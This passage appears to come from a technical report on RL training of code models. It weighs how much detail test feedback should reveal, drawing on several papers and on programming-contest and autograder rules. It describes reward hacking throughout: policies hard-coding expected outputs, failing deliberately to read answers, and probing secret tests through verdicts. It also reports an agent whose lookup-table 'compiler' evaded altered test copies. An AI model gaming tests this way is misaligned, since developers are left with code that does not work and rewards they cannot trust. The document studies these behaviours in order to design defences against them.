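Gehring and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment to prevent this kind of copying. Only the visible tests produced messages, but the reward depended on passing every test in both the visible and hidden sets. This is the all-or-nothing reward in the table above, except that a failure earned −1 instead of 0.

The full reward for a response also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

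`R(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) − β · log( π(a_t | c_t) / ρ(a_t | c_t) )`

Here `r` is the reward from the tests, minus 0.2 for a response without valid code. `a_t` is the response at turn t, `c_t` is the conversation up to that point, π is the policy in training and ρ is the original model. The penalty grows as the policy makes a response more likely than the original model did.

This penalty would do little to stop hard-coding, so the protection has to come from the hidden tests. Gehring and colleagues set β to 0.05 and averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. If training made each token of a hard-coded program 100 times as likely, the penalty would be only 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23, while passing instead of failing raises the reward by 2.

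The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems each model solved with messages, before and after training. In the last two columns, the model wrote 100 programs per problem and could submit ten of them.

| Model | 3 programs, before | 3 programs, after | 100 programs, before | 100 programs, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 3.2 | 12.1 | not given | not given |
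| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5 | 40.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 |

The paper's text gives 38.0 instead of 40.1 for the trained 70B model. The best earlier result on this test set was 29%, from AlphaCodium, which used GPT-4 and chose five programs out of 100. Training helped less when the models could write 100 programs. Gehring and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning made the programs less varied.

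Hard-coding is unlikely to explain the improvement, since a program had to pass hidden tests to count as a solution. The trained models also did better on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the feedback messages came from the original tests but programs were scored on a larger set. Without further training, the 70B model rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+. A policy that had only learned to copy outputs would have failed many of the extra tests. But Gehring and colleagues did not measure how many programs were hard-coded, so some failed attempts may have contained copied values.

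CodeContests problem descriptions already include the visible tests, so removing the expected outputs from the messages would not have hidden them. The new information in the messages was what the policy's own program had done.

### Credit for programs that provoke useful messages

In a repair loop, the reward for the last program also affects the earlier ones. Gehring and colleagues calculated the advantage of each response by summing the rewards from that turn to the end of the episode and subtracting an estimate of the policy's usual total from that point. A wrong first program can therefore get a positive advantage if the policy later repairs it.

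This is useful when the first program is a reasonable attempt that leads to an informative message. But it could teach the policy to submit a program that fails on purpose to read an expected output. The policy would gain little from copying that output if separate hidden tests set the reward, but if the feedback tests set it, training would strengthen both the deliberate failure and the copying.

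In *ExecCritic*, Tao and colleagues used a reward that discourages deliberate failures. A fix earned 1.5 on the first attempt and 1.0 after a revision, so if the agent failed once in order to read a message, it lowered its reward by 0.5. Gehring and colleagues gave the same reward for a correct program on the first attempt as on the third.

*ExecCritic* gives partial credit of 0.1 to a patch that fails the chosen feedback test and 0.2 to one that passes only that test. This could have the opposite effect. Suppose that after a revision, two of eight patches fix the bug, two pass only the chosen test, and four fail it. The mean reward is 0.35, so the patches that pass only the chosen test have an advantage of −0.15.

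Now suppose none of the eight patches fixes the bug, but two fit the chosen test and six fail it. The mean reward is then 0.125, and those two patches each have an advantage of +0.075. An algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards would turn this into about +1.7, the same advantage each success would have if two of eight attempts succeeded completely and rewards were 0 or 1.

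The extra 0.1 has a legitimate purpose, because a genuine partial repair can also pass the chosen test and fail the full suite. Hiding the test's source made copying harder, but the test's output can still include expected values, so a designer who uses this reward has reason to check what passing patches do.

### How much of the improvement depends on the messages

A policy can improve during training without learning to use feedback, simply by getting better at writing first attempts. Gehring and colleagues examined this by training some models to write a single program without reading any messages. They then tested all the models in the usual repair loop, with messages and up to three programs. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

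| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning on successful repair conversations | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one program per episode | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with messages | 16.0 | 40.1 |

Of the 13 points the 70B model gained, about five came from training on single programs and about seven from training in the repair loop. Nearly all of the 8B model's gain came from the repair loop. Fine-tuning on examples of successful repair did not help on the test set, even though the researchers collected 313,639 successful conversations for it.

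They also tested whether the trained models used the content of the messages. They took a wrong program for a different problem, ran it on that problem's visible tests, and showed the resulting message to the model. The loop still ended when the model's own program passed its visible tests, so the model could infer from a new message that its program had failed.

With these unrelated messages, the models repaired fewer programs, and the loss grew with more turns. The chance that at least one of ten repair attempts would succeed fell much less. The models therefore seem to have learned both to write a different program after a failure, which works with almost any message, and to use the message to choose a better one. Before training, they often resubmitted the same program.

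Gehring and colleagues also tried giving the trained models more feedback. CodeContests problems in the validation and test sets have one to seven visible tests, and half have only one. In this experiment, the environment ran each program on 20 tests, including hidden ones, and returned messages for up to eight failures.

| Model and problem set | Visible tests only | Up to 20 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
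| 8B, validation | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| 8B, test | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| 70B, validation | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| 70B, test | 38.0 | 41.2 |

The 70B model gained about three points on each set, while the 8B model's results were mixed. More tests can help by exposing faults that a single visible test misses. But some of the tests in the messages also counted towards the score, so the models could have copied a few of the required outputs. Copying probably explains little of the gain, because problems typically have many more tests and a program had to pass them all.

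*ExecCritic* found a smaller benefit from messages for repairs to whole software projects. Before training, its agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without test messages. After training, it solved 68.3% without them and 72.6% when it could revise its patches using tests that another trained agent had written. So about seven of the 11 points gained came from better first patches and about four from the feedback. Tao and colleagues note that the final system also used more computation, so the result does not show that feedback beats resampling.

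The value of the messages depended on the quality of the tests. When the untrained repair agent used tests written by an untrained model of the same kind, its score fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. With tests written by GPT-5.6, it rose to 65.3%. Tao and colleagues therefore trained a separate agent to write tests, rewarding it for tests that failed on the buggy code, passed on the reference fix, and distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. The share of its tests that met the first two conditions rose from 22.2% to 62.2%.

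### Training on the text of the message

In these repair loops, a message affects training only through what the policy writes after reading it. Hübotter and colleagues (January 2026) use the message to judge the program that has already failed. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works in four steps:

1. The policy writes a program after reading only the task.
2. The environment runs the program and returns a message.
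3. A copy of the model, called the self-teacher, reads the task and the message. It then goes through the original program and calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the self-teacher's, although the policy still sees only the task.

The loss adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities at every position in the program:

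`L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) )`

Here x is the task, f is the feedback and `y_<t` is the program up to position t. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, so it cannot lower the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

This gives each token its own advantage, the logarithm of the self-teacher's probability divided by the policy's. Suppose the policy writes `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` and the self-teacher is shown `expected 2.5, got 3`. The self-teacher might leave the probabilities of the tokens in `sorted(xs)` almost unchanged but reduce the probability of the next token from 0.8 to 0.2. That token's advantage is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, while the tokens in `sorted(xs)` have advantages near zero. With GRPO, every token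 in the failed program has the same negative advantage.

Hübotter and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The model started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, averaged over three runs. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO's advantage depended on how well the model could interpret feedback. It was much smaller with small Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

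### Which kind of feedback helped

The self-teacher could read more than the environment's message. If one of the policy's eight attempts at a problem passed, the researchers could show the self-teacher that program as an example. They tested several combinations in shorter training runs:

| What the self-teacher reads besides the task | Self-teacher's score before training | Policy's score after training |
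| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Passing program | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Message and passing program | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Message, passing program and original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Messages alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% in a somewhat longer run. Adding messages to passing programs raised the score by nearly six points. In the main version of SDPO, the self-teacher reads the message only if none of the eight attempts passed, so the messages help on the problems where GRPO learns nothing because every reward is 0.

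Showing the self-teacher the original attempt made the results worse. Its new program produced the same result as the original in 30% of cases when it had seen the attempt, compared with 10% when it had not. This resembles Gumaan's finding that a failed action in the conversation makes a model more likely to repeat it.

The experiment compared sources of feedback, not levels of detail. None of the four conditions replaced the full message with only a verdict or removed just the expected output, so the results cannot show how much the expected output contributed.

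### Whether expected values can enter the policy's weights

When a program returns a wrong answer, the messages in this experiment include the input, the actual output and the expected output. One example in the paper shows two failed tests with expected outputs of 22.87500 and 25.83333. The self-teacher receives these values, and training moves the policy towards the self-teacher. If the self-teacher favours a branch that returns 2.5 for `[3, 1, 2, 4]`, the policy could learn to write that branch without receiving the message.

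Such a leak would be harder to find than one in a repair loop, where an auditor can see the expected output in the conversation just before the policy copies it. After self-distillation, the prompt contains only the task, and the expected output is stored in the model's parameters.

The loss makes this kind of memorisation slower than direct copying. It weights each possible token by the policy's current probability of writing it, so a token with a probability of 0.0001 has little effect on training, even if the self-teacher gives it 100 times that probability. In the coding runs, the loss compared only the policy's 20 most likely tokens individually and grouped the rest together. Because the self-teacher scores only programs the policy has written, the policy would have to learn an unusual branch a little at a time.

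But the policy had many opportunities to learn. If each of the first 80 training steps used 32 of the 131 problems, as the reported settings suggest, each problem came up about 20 times, with eight attempts each time. A problem that the policy never solved could have produced more than 150 messages.

A hard-coded program that passed the feedback tests would be a more direct route, because SDPO would show it to the self-teacher under the heading "Correct solution" when scoring the failed attempts in the same group. In the example with eight programs, SDPO could use the two hard-coded ones as examples for correcting the four wrong ones.

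The scoring only partly rules out hard-coding. Hübotter and colleagues appear to have trained and scored the policy on the same 131 problems, but they drew the training feedback from a random half of each problem's tests and used the full set for the final score. A program that had memorised the values from half of the tests would normally fail the other half, so hard-coding cannot easily explain the whole improvement. A hard-coded program might still pass if the remaining tests were similar or had only a few possible answers.

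Training and testing on the same problems also makes some comparisons less informative. Hübotter and colleagues note that SDPO outperformed Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but Claude had not been trained on these problems with their tests. GRPO is a fairer comparison because it had the same training problems and tests, but it learned only from rewards, while SDPO could also learn from expected outputs that later counted towards the score. Testing both policies on new problems would show how much of the 7.6-point difference reflects better programming.

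Some evidence suggests that SDPO's advantage does not depend on leaked values. In experiments on science questions and tool use, the environment returned no messages, and the self-teacher received only the policy's successful attempts. SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

Memorisation is a greater risk when training concentrates on one problem. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to search for solutions to individual LiveCodeBench problems, updating the model after each batch of 16 attempts. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for resampling and 35.6% for an ordinary repair conversation. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, first succeeding after 321 attempts. By then, the model had trained on hundreds of results from the same few tests, so such solutions would be worth running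 on new inputs.

### Changing only the message

The most direct way to measure the effect of feedback detail is to train the same policy on the same tasks and change only the message. Gehring and colleagues came close with their training run without messages, but they compared full messages with none, and the number of programs per episode also changed.

Van der Vleuten compared two levels of feedback detail on MBPP. One group of models trained with the message "The code above is wrong. Please fix it." The other trained with error messages or the program's output next to the expected output. Each group contained three models, and the table shows the average percentage of test problems solved after one repair.

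| Message in training | Tested with the short message | Tested with the detailed message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Detailed | 18.7 | 19.9 |

Models trained with the short message did slightly better in both tests, but the differences were small compared with the variation between models trained the same way. When the models sampled their programs at random, one attempt and one repair solved 18.8% of the problems after training with the short message and 18.1% after training with the detailed one. Writing two independent programs solved more, 19.9% and 19.7% respectively.

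The comparison is also weak evidence about the danger of revealing answers. The task description already contained the first test and its expected output, so both groups could copy that value. The detailed message mainly added the actual output or the error. Van der Vleuten compared pass rates and did not measure how often each group hard-coded an answer.

A better experiment would keep the expected outputs out of the task description and vary only whether the messages reveal them. Researchers could then change the inputs in the feedback tests and count the programs that pass the original tests but fail the new ones. They would need to run each version twice, once with the feedback tests setting the reward and once with separate hidden tests setting it. If the example with eight programs is a good guide, revealing the expected outputs should increase hard-coding much more when the feedback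 tests set the reward than when the hidden tests do.

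## Feedback rules in programming contests and classroom autograders

Contest organisers and programming teachers also have to decide how much to reveal about a failed test. Most contests reveal the type of failure but keep the test data secret. They penalise wrong submissions or limit the number of submissions.

### ICPC: a verdict and a time penalty

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams get a few sample cases with each problem and submit programs to a judge, which runs them on secret tests. The judge either accepts a program or rejects it with a label. The labels in ICPC Ateneo's *Contest Rules* include "Runtime Error", "Time Limit Exceeded" and "Wrong Answer".

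A label can be ambiguous. According to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2024) for the World Finals, a program that is both slow and wrong can be labeled for either fault, because the judge reports the first error it finds. A program that misspells "impossible" in its output gets "Wrong Answer", as does one that uses the wrong algorithm.

ICPC ECNA's *Official Rules*, which cover a North American regional contest, add 20 minutes to a team's time for each wrong submission, excluding compile errors, on a problem that the team later solves. A team that solves a problem after 100 minutes and three wrong submissions gets a time of 160 minutes for it. But ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and uses time only to break ties, so a team that solves one more problem than another by guessing still finishes ahead of it.

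Some ICPC problems are interactive: the submitted program exchanges messages with a judge program. The judge may choose each input based on the submission's earlier output, to expose mistakes. Copying answers from an earlier run is then much less useful, because the next run may use different inputs.

### The Olympiad: from tokens to automatic feedback

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, has changed its feedback rules several times. It divides each task into subtasks, which are versions of the problem that vary in difficulty and are scored separately.

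The 2010 draft of IOI's *Competition rules* lists feedback on a limited number of submissions among the changes from 2009. After each submission, contestants saw results on a few simple tests. They had to use a "release token" to see how the program did on the official tests. They then learned the score for each subtask and, if the program failed, the name of a failing test file and the type of failure. They did not see the test data or their program's output.

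The draft guaranteed at least five tokens per task. The IOI task instructions for that year instead allowed two views per task in any 30-minute period. Contestants without a token could still submit, but an unreleased program counted towards the score only if it was their last.

By 2013, the organisers had dropped the tokens. Contestants got full feedback automatically and could submit up to 100 programs per task, one a minute, according to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings held in Brisbane, Australia* (2013). The organisers also shuffled the order of the tests for each submission, which made it harder to track a particular test across submissions.

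The IOI rules for 2026 allow 50 submissions per task, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes. Contestants see their score for each subtask. If a subtask is not fully solved, they also see the number of one failing test and a reason, such as "Output isn't correct" or "Execution timed out". The order of the tests is now fixed, so a contestant can tell whether a change has moved the first failure from test 7 to test 12. This helps with debugging but also makes it easier to collect information about a single test.

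A wrong submission uses up one of the 50 attempts but doesn't lower the contestant's score, because the final score for a subtask is the best that any submission has earned. Within a submission, the score for a subtask is normally the lowest score on any of its tests, so a contestant gains nothing by hard-coding the answer to one test while the program still fails another in the same subtask.

### When the feedback stopped

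On the first day of the 2013 Olympiad, the grading system wrongly marked its machines as faulty and gradually stopped working. Contestants had normal feedback for an hour and delayed feedback for the next two. After that, the system graded only one task, Art Class. The organisers increased the minimum wait between submissions from one minute to 15 to reduce the load, and they extended the contest by half an hour.

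Art Class came with sample images, and the organisers had designed it to be solved with full feedback. The task committee looked for signs that the failure had distorted the scores. Three contestants had earned full marks in the first hour, all on their first attempt. Programs that did well on the sample images also tended to do well on the secret ones.

This is limited evidence that contestants could manage without feedback. The three full scores came from unusually strong programs, written while feedback was still working. The correlation suggests that contestants could use the samples to judge their programs, but it doesn't show how much more they would have improved with results from the secret images. The committee wanted to keep the scores, although it acknowledged that the day had not been fair. Delegates voted 34 to 30 against leaving the scores unchanged, then 36 to 32 to give both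 days equal weight.

In one appeal, a Latvian contestant had submitted two programs, one that solved subtask 2 and another that solved subtasks 1 and 4. The contestant argued that feedback would have made it easy to combine them. The organisers rejected the appeal because the contestant had submitted the second program just over a minute before the end. Under the 2026 rules, the contestant would not need to combine the programs, because each subtask keeps its best score from any submission.

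A faulty test is hard to recognise when its contents are secret. On the second day, one of the data files for the task Robots contained an error. The organisers found it 20 minutes before the end, after a question from a student who had put `assert` statements in a submission. These crash the program if an input breaks a condition that the task guarantees, so a crash can reveal that the test is wrong.

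The error directly affected submissions from 15 contestants, three of whom later received 25 extra points each. The organisers judged that four students had been seriously affected, each losing 30 to 70 minutes looking for a bug that did not exist.

### Codeforces: less during the round, more afterwards

Codeforces, a website that runs regular contests, has traditionally used two sets of tests. Under MikeMirzayanov's formal rules, which are about 13 years old, the site runs each submission on a small set of "pretests" during the round. A contestant whose program fails sees the number of the first failed pretest and the type of failure. After the round, the site takes the contestant's last program that passed the pretests and runs it on the main tests, which decide whether the contestant has solved the problem.

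The value of a problem falls with time, and each earlier submission loses the contestant 50 points unless it does not compile or fails the first pretest. For example, a problem worth 500 points loses 2 points a minute, so a contestant who solves it after 30 minutes and two penalised submissions gets 500 − 60 − 100 = 340 points.

On Codeforces, contestants can attack each other's programs even after those programs pass the pretests, which is called hacking. Anyone who has passed the pretests may give up the right to resubmit in order to read the solutions of others in the same group, or "room". They gain 100 points if they find a valid input on which one of those solutions fails, and lose 50 for an unsuccessful attempt. The contestant whose solution failed loses the points for the problem but can submit again, with the new input added to their pretests.

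These rules may no longer describe normal practice. In *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, someone preparing a round reports that a Codeforces coordinator asked for pretests that match the main tests in every problem. If this is now general policy, the same tests produce the messages and decide the score. The protection then comes mainly from the short messages, which contain no inputs or expected outputs.

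Codeforces reveals more after a contest. According to a comment on Psychotic_D_BKL's blog, users can open the test details some time after the contest ends. They may still not see the whole input. captainkhan (2026), in *A kind request to Codeforces*, describes a program that failed on case 441 of about 9,260 in one test. The message gave the expected value, 3, and the program's value, 6, but the site had cut off the input before the failing case. The user couldn't see the input that caused the failure, so the message was little help in finding the mistake.

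### LeetCode: hidden tests, but no ban on hard-coding

During its contests, LeetCode keeps some tests hidden even when a program fails. According to LeetCode's *What does the Finish Penalty Time column mean in the ranking*, a wrong submission adds a five-minute penalty only if the contestant later solves the problem. In the worked example, a compile error adds no penalty.

LeetCode is unusually tolerant of hard-coded answers. Its *New Contest Rule (Updated in Sep 2024)* (2020) defines hard-coding as using `if-else` statements to handle particular test cases. If such a program passes, LeetCode accepts it and takes no action against the user. The site relies on its hidden tests to catch hard-coding. When organisers find that the tests are too weak, they add more and rerun the accepted programs.

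| Contest | What contestants learn about a failed program | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICPC | type of failure | 20 minutes per wrong submission, if the team later solves the problem |
| IOI, 2010 | subtask scores, a failing test's name and the reason, for a token | two views per task in 30 minutes |
| IOI, 2013 | full feedback on every submission, with tests in random order | 100 submissions per task |
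| IOI, 2026 | subtask scores, plus one failing test's number and the reason | 50 submissions per task |
| Codeforces, older rules | number of the first failed pretest and type of failure | 50 points per earlier submission |
| LeetCode | no details of hidden tests | five minutes per wrong submission, if the contestant later solves the problem |

### Reading secret tests through the verdict

Contestants can learn about secret data even when the judge returns only a verdict. Forišek, in *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, treats the verdict as a covert channel, a way of passing information that the system's designers did not intend. The submitted program can read the secret input and behave differently depending on what it finds.

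Suppose a contestant's median program gets the verdict "Wrong Answer", and the contestant suspects it fails on lists of even length. The contestant adds a line that crashes the program on any such list. If the verdict changes to "Runtime Error", the tests contain one. Further submissions can narrow down the list's length or its first number. If the judge also reports running time, the program can reveal more per submission by pausing for a time that depends on a value in the input.

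Forišek considers tasks with yes-or-no answers the most vulnerable. A contestant who learns enough about the secret inputs can write a program that is wrong in general but gives the right answer on every test. In some types of contest, organisers cannot prevent this and can only make it harder by choosing good tests and limiting what the judge reports.

Feedback that prints the expected and actual values can reveal much more information. In a Codeforces thread started by Duelist1234, users explain how to see an input that the site does not display. The program prints the input as its answer, and the wrong-answer message then shows it as the value found. One user suggests adding a condition so that the program prints only the failing case. This works like adding `print(xs)` to a program whose captured output appears in a pytest report.

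Contests penalize this kind of probing differently. Ten deliberate failures could add 200 minutes to an ICPC team's time, but only if the team eventually solved the problem. At the 2026 Olympiad, the same ten failures would use up a fifth of the permitted submissions but would not lower the score.

Some attacks do not depend on feedback. Forišek describes a submission that produced no output but created a fake version of `fc`, the tool that the judge used to compare files. When the judge ran it, the fake tool copied the correct output into the contestant's file, reported no differences and deleted itself. This is an early human example of the test tampering that researchers now find in coding agents.

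### When using the tests becomes cheating

The Olympiad's rules allow some probing. Contestants break them only if they extract information about the tests and use it to write a program that depends heavily on those tests. As a practical criterion, the rules count a program as cheating only if it would solve significantly fewer tests after the organisers replaced them with equivalent ones, for example by generating the data from a different random seed.

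*ISC procedures and policies* (Łącki, 2022), a document approved by the Olympiad's scientific committee, gives examples of acceptable and suspicious uses of test data. Contestants may add assertions to debug a program, or tune a setting so that it runs in time. They may also choose between approximate methods according to the structure of the input, as long as they did not take the categories of input from the tests. Code that tries to isolate one test is highly suspicious. Łącki's example begins `if size(input_array) == 31337 and input_array[2] == 42` and then calls a method that does not solve the general problem.

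By this standard, the median branch that returns 2.5 for `[3, 1, 2, 4]` would be cheating if the contestant had extracted that list from the tests. The version that adds 0.5 to the second of four sorted numbers would also be cheating, although its condition looks more general. Both would fail on new lists of the same length.

But Łącki allows a contestant to deliberately write a program that fails on many valid inputs and hope that the tests contain none of them. The contestant must have chosen those inputs without using information from the tests. A contestant could therefore ignore even-length lists from the start and keep any points the program earned. The committee also does not normally change the tests during a contest just because they are weak enough for a wrong program to score.

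These policies make sense for a contest, where everyone faces the same tests and a late change could be unfair. They are less suitable for training a model, because the developer wants correct programs. Rewarding a wrong program that happens to pass makes similar programs more likely, whether or not the model has seen the tests. LeetCode's practice of adding tests after finding a weakness is closer to what a training environment needs.

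### Autograders in programming courses

Students usually have days to work on an assignment and can submit many times, so a teacher has to consider how feedback affects their habits as well as their marks. If the autograder finds every mistake for them, they have little reason to write their own tests.

Many courses control when students see their results. Gradescope, a commercial grading service, lets a teacher set each test to be visible immediately, after the deadline, after the teacher publishes the marks, or never. A document from a course at the Technical University of Munich describes a fixed rule. While a task is open, students see results for a few initial tests, which carry no marks. For the other tests, they see their points and either "OK" or the type of the first failure.

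The Munich system also groups its tests, and each group earns the lowest score of any test in it. In the document's example, one group is worth 3 points and another 7. A student who fails a single test in the 7-point group gets 3 points in total. If that test earns half marks, the group earns 4 points and the total is 7. Under this rule, a program for the median task that hard-coded the answer to `[3, 1, 2, 4]` but failed `[10, 20]` would earn no points for the hard-coded test if both tests were in the same group.

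Marmoset, which Jaime Spacco and colleagues developed at the University of Maryland, limits feedback with tokens, much as the Olympiad did in 2010. Students who pass the public tests can use a token to see how many of the "release tests" their program passes and the names of the first two it fails. The tokens come back after a set time, typically a day, so students who start early can check their results more often. A student can tell what to investigate from a name such as `test_even_length` without seeing the input or the answer.

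Students using Web-CAT, an autograder from Virginia Tech, submit their own tests with their program, and the thoroughness of those tests counts towards the mark. When a program fails one of the teacher's tests, Web-CAT can give a hint instead of showing the test, so students still have to find an input that shows the fault.

Baniassad and colleagues (2021) studied a regression penalty as another way to reduce reliance on the autograder. The penalty takes marks away when a new submission scores lower than an earlier one, which gives students a reason to check a change before submitting it. It would also make guessing answers from a count riskier, because a wrong guess can lower the score. However, the penalty could discourage useful experiments, because a student who abandons a poor method for a better one may score lower at first.

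### What carries over to trained models

Scoring tests in groups should help in training as it does in contests, because a single copied answer no longer earns partial credit. But it also makes rewards rarer, so a policy that can solve only part of a task may learn more slowly.

The Olympiad's replacement criterion is also useful because it doesn't depend on the programmer's intent. If a program's pass rate falls sharply on new inputs of the same kind, the program depends on the original tests, whether the policy copied an answer or made an honest mistake that those tests missed.

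Limits on submissions protect a training environment less than they protect a contest. An Olympiad contestant gets one set of 50 attempts at a task. A policy that writes up to three programs per episode, in groups of eight episodes, can submit up to 480 programs for a task it is given 20 times during training. It doesn't retain messages from earlier episodes as a person would, so a limit of three still restricts what it can read and copy within one episode. But if a program with hard-coded answers earns a reward, training makes the policy more likely to write that program again.

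A time penalty has no effect on a policy unless the environment includes it in the reward. *ExecCritic*, for example, gave a smaller reward for a fix that needed a revision, which works much like ICPC's penalty for wrong submissions on solved problems.

The threat of disqualification doesn't carry over directly either. Written rules can influence a finished model, as Gomez's experiment showed. During training, however, whenever hard-coding passes the reward tests, a policy that obeys a rule against it earns less reward than one that breaks the rule. A developer can give detected hard-coding a low reward, but shortcuts the detector misses will still earn full reward and become more common.

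Contest organisers who find a faulty test afterwards can also repair it, rerun the submitted programs and change the scores. In a training run, the wrong reward may already have changed the model's parameters. Correcting the score doesn't reverse that change, so the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there.

The Olympiad releases its test data after each contest so that contestants and team leaders can check the marks. This is safe because the contest is over. In training, however, a policy may get the same task again in the next pass through the data, and any tests it has already seen are no longer hidden.

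## Ways to give detail while limiting what can be copied

Designers who want to show some failure detail can limit how many answers the policy reads, leave answers out of the messages, or change the inputs so that copied answers stop working. Computing reward on separate tests keeps copied answers from earning reward, while the designs below give the policy fewer chances to copy.

### Rationing the failures

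An environment can describe only some of the failures after each run. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested this on Python tasks where the program had to work correctly and resist attacks. They gave each task visible and hidden tests that covered different kinds of behaviour. For example, a hidden test might use another text encoding or another form of the same attack. The model could revise its program twice. The hidden tests ran only once, at the end, and no message contained their inputs or results.

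One kind of message described at most two failures per round, starting with security failures and then failures the model had not yet seen. For each failure, it gave the test's name, a description of the property being tested and the end of the error output. Another kind contained the raw logs of every visible failure. Both conditions started from the same first programs, so any difference came from the repairs.

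| | At most two failures, structured | All raw logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First programs | 465 | 465 |
| Programs the model revised | 252 | 252 |
| Failed the hidden tests at first, passed after revision | 80 | 83 |
| Passed the hidden tests at first, failed after revision | 0 | 3 |
| Average feedback tokens per first program | about 202 | about 178 |

When the researchers compared the final programs in pairs, the one produced with the structured message was better in six pairs, the one produced with the raw logs was better in six, and the other 453 pairs were ties. Limiting the detail therefore seems to have hurt repair little or not at all. But many programs may have failed only one or two visible tests, in which case both messages described the same failures. The experiment also had only 31 tasks, and none of its comparisons was statistically significant.

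Rationing did not make the visible tests a better guide to the hidden ones. Of the 147 programs that passed every visible test only after revision with structured messages, 38 (26%) failed a hidden test. With raw logs, 37 of 147 (25%) did. Of the 213 programs that passed every visible test on the first attempt, 12 (6%) failed a hidden test. Some models may have fitted their programs to the visible tests, but the tasks that needed revision were probably also harder. Liang and colleagues did not count hard-coded programs.

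The number of answers a model can read depends on how many failures each message shows and how many messages the model receives. Two failures in each of two messages reveal up to four tests, and the median program has only two failing tests. Showing the model new failures first helps with repair but also reveals more answers. A designer worried about copying could instead draw every message for a task from the same few tests, so that later episodes reveal nothing new.

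Rationing also fails if the policy can get the tests elsewhere. The test script in Gabor and colleagues' benchmark stops after a fixed number of failures, but the agent can open the file that contains all the visible cases.

Another option is to give full details of some tests and only a total for the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that does this while automatically improving AI agents. The agents doing the work see details of only the training cases, and the system takes only the pass rate from the held-out cases. One round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The paper treats this as evidence that the improvement was real, but the held-out result is a net gain of only two cases.

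### Naming the kind of error

A message can leave out the values and name the kind of error, such as "wrong value for an even-length list". The environment can produce broad labels such as "crash", "timeout" and "wrong value" automatically, but someone who knows the task has to write the more useful ones.

Such labels give the policy no answer to copy, but they help little when it has misread the task. The structured messages in Liang and colleagues' experiment combined a description of the property with error output, so the results don't show how well a description works by itself.

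Some labels reveal more than they seem to. Suppose the expected output is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. A policy that is guessing may need 999 submissions to identify the number if the label is only "wrong value", but at most ten if the label is "too high" or "too low", because it can halve the range each time. If each test has its own label, the policy can search for all the expected outputs at once.

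A program can also be written so that its label reveals something about a hidden input, as in the contest attacks that Forišek described. With four possible labels, each submission reveals up to two bits, so five submissions would be enough to read a number below 1,000.

### Changing the inputs

An environment can show the full details of a failure if it uses different inputs on the next run. If the task is to compute a median, the policy might read `input [3, 1, 2, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3`, and the environment would then test its next program on `[7, 1, 9, 4]`, whose median is 5.5. A branch that returns 2.5 for the old list wouldn't help the program pass, but the example is still just as useful for fixing the bug.

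The new inputs must differ in ways that a program cannot undo. If the environment only shuffles the list, a program can sort it and look up `(1, 2, 3, 4)` in a table. If it instead adds 10 to every number, the special-cased program that returns `ys[1] + 0.5` still gives the right answer, because the two middle numbers are still 1 apart.

In one environment from the Avalon-M1 training run, Zarov and colleagues asked agents to build a C compiler. The sandbox contained the public test programs and gcc, an existing compiler that the agents' tools needed for other steps. The environment also graded each compiler on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing, to catch stored answers.

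One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the outputs in a table. Before looking up a program, the agent's "compiler" removed comments and spacing and replaced every name with the same placeholder, so an altered copy looked identical to the original. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289.

Rewriting constants and adding unnecessary parentheses and empty statements made the table miss 98.6% of the programs. An agent could presumably learn to undo those changes too. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for each build the complete fix, because a stored output doesn't help with a program the agent has never seen.

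Simple changes can be enough when the submission can't undo them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a task in which a model must find a rule for which trains are eastbound. An honest answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car, but a model can also pass a weak check by stating that `train0` is eastbound. The paper's method tests the answer on a logically equivalent version of the task. If that version renames the train, the rule about red cars still works but the statement about `train0` fails. The C compiler, by contrast, was a program, so it could process the altered text before using its table.

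Fresh inputs need correct expected outputs, which usually means running a trusted reference solution. They also add luck, because some draws may be easier than others. For example, a program that fails only on even-length lists might pass after a useless edit because the new lists all had odd length. The environment can reduce this luck by keeping the kind of input fixed and changing only the numbers. It should also give the same draw to every attempt in a training group, so that differences in reward reflect the programs, not the inputs. Generating good new inputs is much harder for large software projects, where tests often depend on hand-made files and objects.

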